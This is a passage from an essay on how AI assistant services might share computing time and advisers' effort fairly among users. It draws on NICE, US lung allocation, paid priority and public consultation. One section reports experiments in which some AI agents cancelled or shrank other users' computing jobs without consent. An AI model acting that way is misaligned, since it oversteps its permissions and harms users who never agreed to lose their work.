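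The two rules also respond differently when demand changes. If 50 more emergencies arrive when there are 150 places, the ranked queue serves all 150 emergencies and nobody else. With reserved shares, the other groups' chances stay the same, but an emergency's chance of being served falls from 75% to 50%. Reserved shares therefore protect people with ordinary problems from others who exaggerate theirs, but the exaggeration makes people with real emergencies less likely to get help.

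Moon and Guha's basic model does not give one group's unused places to another. With 250 places, emergencies would get 125 for only 100 people, so 25 places would go unused while 75 people in the other groups got nothing. Moon and Guha assume this to keep the mathematics simple, and they note that many real systems redistribute the surplus. An assistant certainly should, because it can't save idle processor time for later.

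Another reason not to leave the lowest group with nothing is that neglect may make their needs more urgent. Moon and Guha cite Joanne Passaro, who argued that single men in North America came last for every kind of housing help, and that policies meant to protect women and children were making those men more desperate. An advice line could similarly create emergencies if it ignored every routine question about rent arrears until the landlord went to court. Moon and Guha model a single round of allocation, so their figures leave this effect out.

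A mixture looks better than either rule alone. The service could rank most places by urgency and reserve perhaps a tenth for everybody else.

### Buying more computing

An AI company can buy more processors, whereas a hospital can't order more kidneys. The extra capacity can help Cal without making Ben wait, so weights seem unnecessary.

Weights on computing time would matter only when requests arrive faster than the servers can process them. The auction that Harris and colleagues propose would also sort requests only at those times. NICE, by contrast, faces an opportunity cost with every drug it approves.

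A charity pays for computing and advisers from the same budget. If it spends another £1,000 on computing, it has £1,000 less for staff, and somebody who needed an adviser may not get one. The charity then has to compare benefits to different people from one pot of money, as the NHS does. Weights would probably make the most difference to how advisers' time is shared out, because that time is expensive and the service cannot quickly add more of it.

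### Letting some users pay

NHS patients cannot pay for more weight in NICE's calculations, but AI companies sell better service and may use the money to support free users. Cal might then benefit from a system that gives paying users priority, if there would otherwise be no free service.

Suppose a service gives full answers to 300 of its 1,000 users by lottery, so everyone has a 30% chance. It then lets 100 users pay for a guaranteed full answer. They would have received about 30 of the answers anyway, so they now take 70 more. If their fees pay for at least 70 extra full answers, the other 900 users are no worse off:

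| Extra answers that the fees pay for | Chance for each of the other 900 |
|---|---|
| 20 | 24% |
| 70 | 30% |
| 200 | 44% |

An operator that defends paid priority as a way to help free users should publish this kind of comparison, because selling priority may help only the seller. If 100 identical people are waiting and each buys priority for fear of being overtaken, they all pay and wait as long as before. *Gainers and Losers in Priority Services* (Gershkov and Winter, 2023) shows that a monopolist's priority service can leave every customer worse off, because the company takes more in fees than customers gain from being served in a better order. Customers as a group can gain if priority brings in people who would not otherwise have used the service.

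A provider could also share the fees with the people who wait. In the model in *Paid Priority in Service Systems* (Frazelle and Katok, 2024), customers as a whole do better than under first come, first served if the provider shares a large enough part of the fees. An AI service could instead compensate those who wait with extra computing at a quieter hour. But in the paper's experiments, people who lost little by waiting bought priority too often. Even without compensation, the fee that should have reduced the total loss from waiting the most achieved barely a third of the predicted reduction. The model also leaves out differences in income, so it cannot show whether people like Cal would gain.

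Only 3% of American households pay for AI for personal use, according to Bisaha's *A handful of American households pay for AI* (2026). Advertising and companies' subscriptions bring in more money. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) reports that advertising was earning $1 billion a year by the end of August and credits it with helping to keep ChatGPT available to over a billion weekly users. That is about $1 per user per year, which would buy about 20,000 tokens of output from GPT-6 Astra at the standard price. Cross-subsidy can clearly pay for a basic service on a small model, but it is much less clear that it could pay for careful checking or human advisers.

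### Small stakes that recur

NICE's decision on one drug may affect a thousand patients for years, but most requests to an assistant have low stakes. Working out the right weight for a question about vitamins could easily take more effort than answering it, so an operator should have the assistant answer most requests without using weights.

But small disadvantages add up when they always fall on the same people. Suppose a service can double-check 30% of its answers. If it chooses them by lottery, a user who asks ten questions has less than a 3% chance of never getting a checked answer. If it always checks answers for the same 30% of users, the other 70% never get one. When requests recur, the operator should look at how much help each user gets over a month as well as at each decision.

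Weights would also be easier to test in an assistant than in health care. An assistant's operator can change a weight and see within days who waited longer, and most mistakes will do little damage. A transplant committee can only simulate its rules before adopting them, then wait years for the results.

### Loyalty to one user

People who ask an assistant for help expect it to be on their side. *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (2026) starts from this expectation and holds that an AI agent acting for one person must stay loyal to that person when it talks to someone whose interests may differ. If Ben finds out that his assistant tried less hard to help him because Ana was worse off, he may reasonably feel betrayed.

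One solution would be to give every user a separate agent and let the agents work out who gets what. Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, tested this in four simulated settings, comparing a single agent that served everybody with a team in which each user had their own. In one setting, 4 to 16 researchers shared a budget of computing that was too small for all their jobs. In another, urgent patients contacted a fully booked clinic, and success meant booking the urgent patient in time and also finding a new appointment for the routine patient who had to make way. A third involved programmers trying to merge fixes before a deadline. The results for Claude Opus 5, with team members free to message each other, were:

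| Setting | Measure | One agent for all | One agent each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | Share of the best possible value | 64% | 30% |
| Clinic | Both patients booked | 84% | 71% |
| Merging fixes | Share of the best possible value | 92% | 81% |

In the fourth setting, where agents arranged group meals and trips, the single agent honoured a particular user's request about twice as often as the teams did.

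Excessive loyalty doesn't seem to explain most of these failures. As teams sharing the computing budget grew from four agents to sixteen, the proportion of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that ever did anything fell from 66% to 10%. At the clinic, Opus 5 often booked an urgent patient for a later day instead of moving a routine appointment. The single agent could also see every request, while the team members had to work out the situation from messages.

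GPT and Qwen agents cancelled or shrank other users' computing jobs without consent about four to seven times per run, while Opus 5 never did. Runs with such interference usually produced more total value than runs of the same scenario without it, so a high total can come with treatment that users would object to. Two of the three measures in the table are totals, so they can't show whether a single agent would treat the worst-off better.

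Simple changes closed most of the gap. In the computing setting, Paliskara and colleagues kept one agent per user but added a leader with no jobs of its own and told it to put the most valuable work first. Teams serving four and eight users then did better than the single agent, but the largest teams did not. At the clinic, Opus 5 teams succeeded 95% of the time once they were told to book urgent patients the same day and to act on information from any caller.

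These results suggest separating the job of helping each user from the job of dividing effort among users, much as health care does. A doctor does the best they can for each patient, within limits that NICE and the hospital set for everybody. An assistant can likewise work entirely for its user with whatever effort it has, while a separate scheduler applies the weights. Users can't reasonably expect to come first in every queue, but they can expect the assistant to tell them when it has given only a quick answer and how to ask for more help.

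The scheduler should be ordinary software rather than a language model with instructions about fairness. *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* tested 26 models and found that even leading ones often failed to keep their priorities stable when users' instructions conflicted. Those tests were about rank, such as whether a chief executive's instruction overrides an engineer's, and a model might do better or worse at weighing need. But an ordinary program can easily multiply a gain by 1.7, and it will do so the same way for every user.

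## Who should set the weights?

The organisation that deploys an assistant is usually best placed to set its weights, because it knows what the service is for. It also has its own interests, so it needs outside limits and a way for users to object. NICE and the US transplant network have both long set weights in public, and people still dispute the results.

### The candidates

The developer that trains the model could set one rule for every service built on it, which would protect users from careless operators. But a developer can't know whether an "urgent" request on a particular service is about a visit from a bailiff or a broken printer, and it has a financial interest in the rule because it sells extra effort. A company with a billion users would also be applying the same way of dividing help to people in very different countries.

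A charity or council that deploys the assistant knows much more about its cases, but it may favour the ones that suit it. A council's assistant might give little weight to complaints about the council, and a charity paid per closed case might favour the quick ones.

Users live with the consequences of the weights and know how a delay affects them. But if an operator lets them vote, 900 people with routine questions can outvote 50 with emergencies. Asking people before they know which problem they will have helps, since participants in the tree-harvesting game were more willing to help the disadvantaged when they didn't know their own position. A survey of users still leaves out people who never reached the service.

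Experts can tell whether a weight will do what its supporters expect. A lung surgeon knows, for example, that a very short patient can accept few donors' lungs. But surgeons have no special knowledge of how much one patient's loss should count against another's.

A public authority can bind private companies, and voters can remove the politicians responsible for it. It may also have other goals. The British government raised NICE's threshold as part of a trade deal that spared British medicines from American tariffs. The deal may have been good for the country, but it had little to do with what a QALY is worth to patients.

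Several groups can split the work of setting the weights. Users and the wider public can say which losses matter most, experts can work out the weights that follow from those judgments, and an authority can forbid the worst rules.

### Four conditions for a fair process

The philosopher Norman Daniels and the psychiatrist James Sabin argued in *Limits to Health Care* (1997) that people will go on disagreeing about how to ration care, so health organisations need a process that people can accept even when they lose. They called it *accountability for reasonableness*, and it has four conditions:

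1. **Publicity.** The organisation publishes its decisions and its reasons.
2. **Relevance.** The reasons are ones that fair-minded people would accept as relevant to meeting different people's needs from limited resources.
3. **Revision and appeals.** People can challenge a decision, and the organisation can change it when new evidence or arguments appear.
4. **Regulation.** Somebody makes sure that the organisation meets the first three conditions.

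An advice line could meet the first condition with a single web page. Appeals are harder. A tenant with a hearing tomorrow can't wait a month for a panel, so the operator would need a quick way to have a human review the decision. A mother whom SAHELI leaves off the weekly list can't appeal, because she doesn't know the list exists.

The obvious objection is that these conditions can leave the weights undetermined. Ben can point out that he would gain most and Ana that she is worse off, and both reasons are relevant. The conditions would stop a charity from favouring its donors' relatives, but they don't fix whether Ana's weight should be 1.2 or 1.7, so two charities could follow the process perfectly and publish different numbers.

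In *Four Unsolved Rationing Problems* (1994), Daniels asked how much priority to give the worst-off, when to prefer fair chances to best outcomes, when many small benefits outweigh a few large ones, and when to leave such questions to a democratic process.

Where reasonable people would accept any value from 1.2 to 1.7, a fair process seems a good way to choose. But such a process doesn't make every result fair, as a fair lottery arguably does. If a well-run public meeting voted to give disabled users a weight of zero, the decision would still be wrong, so some limits have to come from outside the process.

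### Ten hours with NICE

In 2025 NICE paid an independent agency to discuss its severity modifier with members of the public, for an exercise called *NICE Listens*. The agency recruited 30 people, and 23 of them completed all four workshops, which took ten hours in total. Participants questioned experts with opposing views and acted as a NICE committee deciding which treatments to approve. Each could earn up to £375, so paying them cost at most £11,250, though the agency's own work must have cost far more.

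Many participants accepted from the start that severe illness should get extra weight. They could not see the reasons for the cut-offs or the weights of 1.2 and 1.7, and some asked for a sliding scale. According to NICE, very few had understood beforehand that approving a drug brings the health service no extra money. Learning this changed their views significantly. Many came to think that NICE should use the severity modifier sparingly, for treatments that work very well, and they were surprised that NICE doesn't know which patients lose out.

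They also disliked how often the extra weight went to drugs for terminal cancer. Many preferred palliative care to slightly prolonging the lives of people near death. Campaigners for Enhertu wanted almost the opposite, so an organisation that heard only from campaigners would get a very different idea of what the public wants.

Participants mostly opposed giving extra weight to conditions that affect disadvantaged groups. They wanted NICE to treat people equally whatever their background, feared a public backlash, and doubted that this was NICE's job. A small number of younger participants from ethnic minorities strongly disagreed and thought the extra weight essential for fair health care. The majority view is hard to rely on because NICE chose the group for its variety and did not try to make it statistically representative, so a few different recruits could have changed the balance. Some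 of those who disagreed with the majority may also have known more than the rest about how disadvantage affects patients.

Participants' opinions weren't always consistent. Some wanted NICE to raise its ordinary threshold instead of using a modifier, although that would also take money from other patients, which worried them elsewhere. Ten hours may have been too short. Of the 20 who filled in the final questionnaire, four said they only sometimes had enough information, and ten expected their input to make a difference.

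NICE is using the findings to design its larger survey, and its recommendations include research into which social groups lose care when spending on new treatments rises. The dialogue could not have produced a numerical weight, since nobody asked the participants for one. It was much better at showing which facts change people's minds, and the operator of an advice line could learn that from a few evenings with 20 clients.

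### Comparing criteria two at a time

The American transplant network did ask people for numbers. When OPTN was designing the composite score for lungs, it invited patients, professionals and the public to compare criteria in pairs, using a method called the *analytic hierarchy process*. Suppose somebody thinks urgency is twice as important as survival after the transplant and three times as important as distance, and that survival is three times as important as distance. These answers don't quite agree, because twice three is six. The method smooths them out by taking the geometric mean of each row:

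| | Urgency | Survival | Distance | Geometric mean | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urgency | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1.82 | 53% |
| Survival | 1/2 | 1 | 3 | 1.14 | 33% |
| Distance | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1 | 0.48 | 14% |

The arithmetic is simple, but "survival is three times as important as distance" is hard to interpret without knowing how much survival and how many miles are being compared. A person might say that survival matters far more than distance and still not want to fly a lung across the country to give somebody an extra week. OPTN partly addressed this by publishing a tool that let anybody change the weights and see how the order of candidates changed (Organ Donation and Transplantation Alliance, *Changes in Lung Allocation*, 2021).

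The final weights were 25% for survival on the waiting list, 25% for survival after transplant, 25% for children and past donors together, 15% for biology that makes a patient hard to match, and 10% for distance. These round figures suggest that the committee used the public's answers as a guide and then applied its own judgement. For kidneys, the committee worked from simulated results, which let people judge consequences they can picture.

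### The dispute over lungs

The lung score came into use in March 2023. A review by Krynychka and Hartwig (2026), in *Improving equity of access/transparency in organ allocation*, reports that transplant rates rose in early studies. But procurement staff were skipping patients more often. In autumn 2025 the lung committee planned to give more help to patients with blood type O, who can accept lungs only from type O donors. OPTN's board told the committee to deal with the skipping first, by making lungs easier to place.

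The committee met on 17 November. Officials from HRSA, OPTN's federal overseer, argued that skipping had affected about 90% of patients on the waiting list. They said compliance had fallen most in the Northeast and Midwest, where the new score had changed allocation most, and that the legal costs were taking money from patients.

Committee members replied that skipping had already been falling for two months without a rule change. One member pointed out that each hospital has an hour to answer the first notice and then half an hour for each patient, so working through 20 patients could take 11 hours however close together the hospitals are. The minutes (OPTN, 2025) record 12 votes for leaving the score alone while watching the trend. The vice chair then asked which option members would choose if the board insisted on acting. Nine chose a 15% weight for distance with a steeper scale, and three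 abstained.

Three days later the board adopted that option as an emergency measure, by 30 votes to 2. According to the board's own summary (OPTN, 2025), the committee was unanimously uncomfortable with any change. So the patient groups were right that the board overrode its experts by making a change, although it took the experts' advice on which change to make.

Campaigners also said that the five points came from medical criteria. That is only partly true. According to OPTN's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy* (2025), every other part of the score shrank in proportion:

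| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Survival on the waiting list | 25 | 23.61 |
| Survival after transplant | 25 | 23.61 |
| Biology (blood type, antibodies, height) | 15 | 14.17 |
| Children and past donors | 25 | 23.61 |
| Distance ("placement efficiency") | 10 | 15 |

About 3.6 of the five points came from survival and biology, and the other 1.4 from children and past donors.

The new distance scale matters more than the 5 points for blood type. Under the old formulas, a patient whose hospital was 1,000 nautical miles from the donor got about 1.25 points fewer than one at 400 miles. Now the difference is 9 points. A type O patient at 1,000 miles used to be 3.75 points ahead of an otherwise identical type AB patient at 400 miles, because of the blood type points, and is now 4.28 points behind. People arguing publicly about percentages can easily miss a change like that.

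It is uncertain how much harm this will do. In the simulations, lungs travelled about 100 miles less, and the first 25 places on a typical list involved 14 hospitals instead of 16. Deaths on the waiting list rose slightly, but by less than the margin of error. Short patients, who already wait longer and are more often women, seemed most at risk. The modelling was rushed, and the data came from 2024, when staff were placing about 15% of lungs out of sequence.

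The Lung Transplant Foundation (2026), supported by 17 other patient groups, complained in February that nobody had consulted the public or explained why the committee's view had not prevailed. The change took effect on 7 May 2026, nearly six months after the emergency vote, and that delay rather weakens the case for having skipped consultation. Public comment ran from 20 May to 3 July (OPTN, 2026). Transplant doctors from several states asked for a reversal on the consultation page for OPTN's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy*. An update from the Lung Transplant Foundation reported that nearly 350 people had commented using a campaign's template. Patients who might gain from shorter journeys have no campaign, so these comments are good evidence of strong feeling only among organised patients.

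At least one commenter changed his mind. Neeraj Sinha, who works for a member of the network, first called for a reversal. Two weeks later he told OPTN that giving distance more weight might discourage hospitals from letting patients become desperately ill before transplant, though deaths could rise at first.

OPTN's (2026) agenda for the board's August meeting included no vote on lungs. The change will expire in May 2027 unless the board makes it permanent or replaces it. By Daniels and Sabin's conditions, the board did badly on hearing objections in advance and fairly well on revision, since the expiry date forces it to reconsider the change. But the board never showed that distance was why staff skipped patients.

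### A food charity's vote

412 Food Rescue, a charity in Pittsburgh, sends surplus food to organisations that feed people. Someone has to decide which organisation gets each donation, and the nearest one often isn't the one that needs it most. In *WeBuildAI* (2019), Min Kyung Lee and colleagues let a small group of the charity's staff, volunteers, donors and recipient organisations build the rule for deciding who gets each donation.

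Each participant compared pairs of possible recipients that differed in travel time, poverty, access to food, size, and how recently they had received a donation. A program learned a model of that person's choices. Participants could also write their own scoring rule and then choose whether the rule or the learned model represented them better. For each new donation, every model ranks the possible recipients, and the system combines the rankings with a *Borda count*, which gives a recipient more points the higher each model places it.

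The participants also decided how much each group's vote should count. On average, they gave 46% of the weight to the charity's staff, 24% to recipient organisations, 19% to volunteers and 11% to donors. So even the people the charity served thought its staff should have the largest say, presumably because staff see the whole operation.

When the researchers ran the combined rule on past donations, it sent more food to poorer areas than staff had, without noticeably longer journeys. Participants thought the process was fair, and building the models exposed inconsistencies in how staff had been deciding. The group was small, the partner was friendly, and the test used old records, so the study can't show whether people would still support the rule after somebody lost a regular delivery. Still, this is the closest precedent for an advice line. The number of participants was manageable, and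 they chose between cases instead of naming weights.

### Developers' rules and the law

AI developers publish documents about how their models should behave, but these include little guidance on dividing effort among users. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026) organises its guidance under five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. None of the five is a rule for choosing between users who compete for the same computing time or adviser. Earlier versions ranked the instructions of OpenAI, the business using the model and the user, but this ranking only determines whose instruction prevails within a conversation, not which conversation gets more effort.

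Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, comes slightly closer. It allows a business to tell Claude how to prioritise different users, and says Claude should generally comply. In practice, both companies leave the choice to the operator, except for the large part they make themselves through their prices.

The public has had some say in how chatbots behave. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles for a model. Meta held a forum on chatbots in four countries that year, and in 2025 OpenAI asked more than 1,000 people around the world to judge sample answers. These exercises were mainly about what a model should say, for example on contested subjects. One principle from the Anthropic exercise favoured answers that are accessible to people with disabilities, but it didn't address who goes without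 help. Future exercises could easily include a question about who should wait when help is scarce.

The law forbids some allocation rules and requires extra effort in some cases. Britain's Equality Act 2010 bars service providers from discriminating by race, sex, disability and several other characteristics. The ban also covers neutral-looking rules that put one of these groups at a particular disadvantage, unless the provider can justify them. Providers must also make reasonable adjustments for disabled people, which may well mean giving them more of an adviser's time. The protected characteristics do not include poverty, but a separate section of the Act requires public authorities to consider how their strategic decisions could reduce inequalities caused by social and economic disadvantage. Scotland brought that duty into force in 2018 and Wales in 2021, after ministers had not done so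 in England.

The European Union's AI Act treats a system as high-risk if public authorities use it to decide eligibility for essential benefits, or if it sets priorities among emergency calls or patients. Operators will have to ensure human oversight of such systems, and public bodies will have to assess the effects on fundamental rights. An amendment has postponed these duties to December 2027, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The duties probably won't cover a charity's queue for debt advice. None of these laws sets an equity weight, so an operator that obeys them still has to choose one.

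### Combining split opinions

Suppose five people on a charity's panel propose weights for emergencies of 1, 1.5, 2, 3 and 20. The mean is 5.5 and the median is 2. If the last person says 100 instead of 20, the mean rises to 21.5 and the median stays at 2. A strong reason to use the median is that nobody can get a better result for themselves by exaggerating, as long as everybody prefers a result closer to their own figure.

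But the median can be a figure that hardly anybody supports, as in the American survey, where most people were near one extreme or the other. The operator can then let people rank outcomes instead. Suppose 100 people consider who should get the spare unit of effort:

| People | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 who care mostly about total benefit | Ben | Ana | Cal |
| 35 who care mostly about the worst-off | Cal | Ana | Ben |
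| 20 in between | Ana | Ben | Cal |

If people vote only for their first choice, Ben wins with 45 votes. A Borda count, with two points for first place and one for second, gives Ana 120 points, Ben 110 and Cal 70. Ana would also beat Ben by 55 to 45 and Cal by 65 to 35 in head-to-head votes. Most people would find Ana an acceptable compromise, although only 20 put her first.

If the service repeats the vote for every case, the 35 people who care mostly about the worst-off might lose every time, and so might everybody like Cal. A charity could instead divide its effort in proportion to opinion, so that about a third follows the minority's rule. This respects both sides better, but it makes sense only if both rules are decent. A rule that discriminates by race should get no share of the effort, however many people support it.

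### Whose views get collected

All these methods assume that the operator knows what people think. Asking them is expensive, so developers often have a model guess what a person with a given profile would prefer. The guesses are better for some people than for others. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (Ding, Gao and colleagues, 2026) treats the choice of whom to ask as an allocation problem itself, since only a limited number of real answers can be collected.

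They score each person from 0 to 1 by how accurately the training data represent that person's preferences. The value of asking one more question is then roughly:

expected gain in accuracy × fixed weight × (current accuracy + 0.5)^(ρ − 1)

The fixed weight lets an operator favour a group that matters especially to its service. The last part favours people whom the data represent badly. When ρ (rho) is 1, this part has no effect and the system maximises average accuracy. In the main test of the alternative, ρ is −5, which amounts to Atkinson's formula with an ε of 6 and 0.5 added to every level. Somebody for whom the system's accuracy is 0.6 then gets about 4.2 times the weight of somebody for whom it is 0.9.

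Ding and colleagues prove that maximising average accuracy can leave one group below its minimum standard even when there are enough questions to bring every group up to its minimum. In their experiments, they gave extra weight to a chosen group and to badly represented people, and collected real answers for 20% of the comparisons. Models trained on the resulting data closed 75% to 86% of the average gap between training on guesses alone and training on real answers alone.

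Those training experiments used fictional profiles with synthetic preferences, so the figures may not carry over to real tenants and debtors. The system also finds its weak spots by comparing one model's predictions with those of three stronger models. If all four are wrong about a group in the same way, the system will miss the error and won't ask those people. An operator can guard against this by choosing some respondents at random and recruiting some from outside its own list of users.
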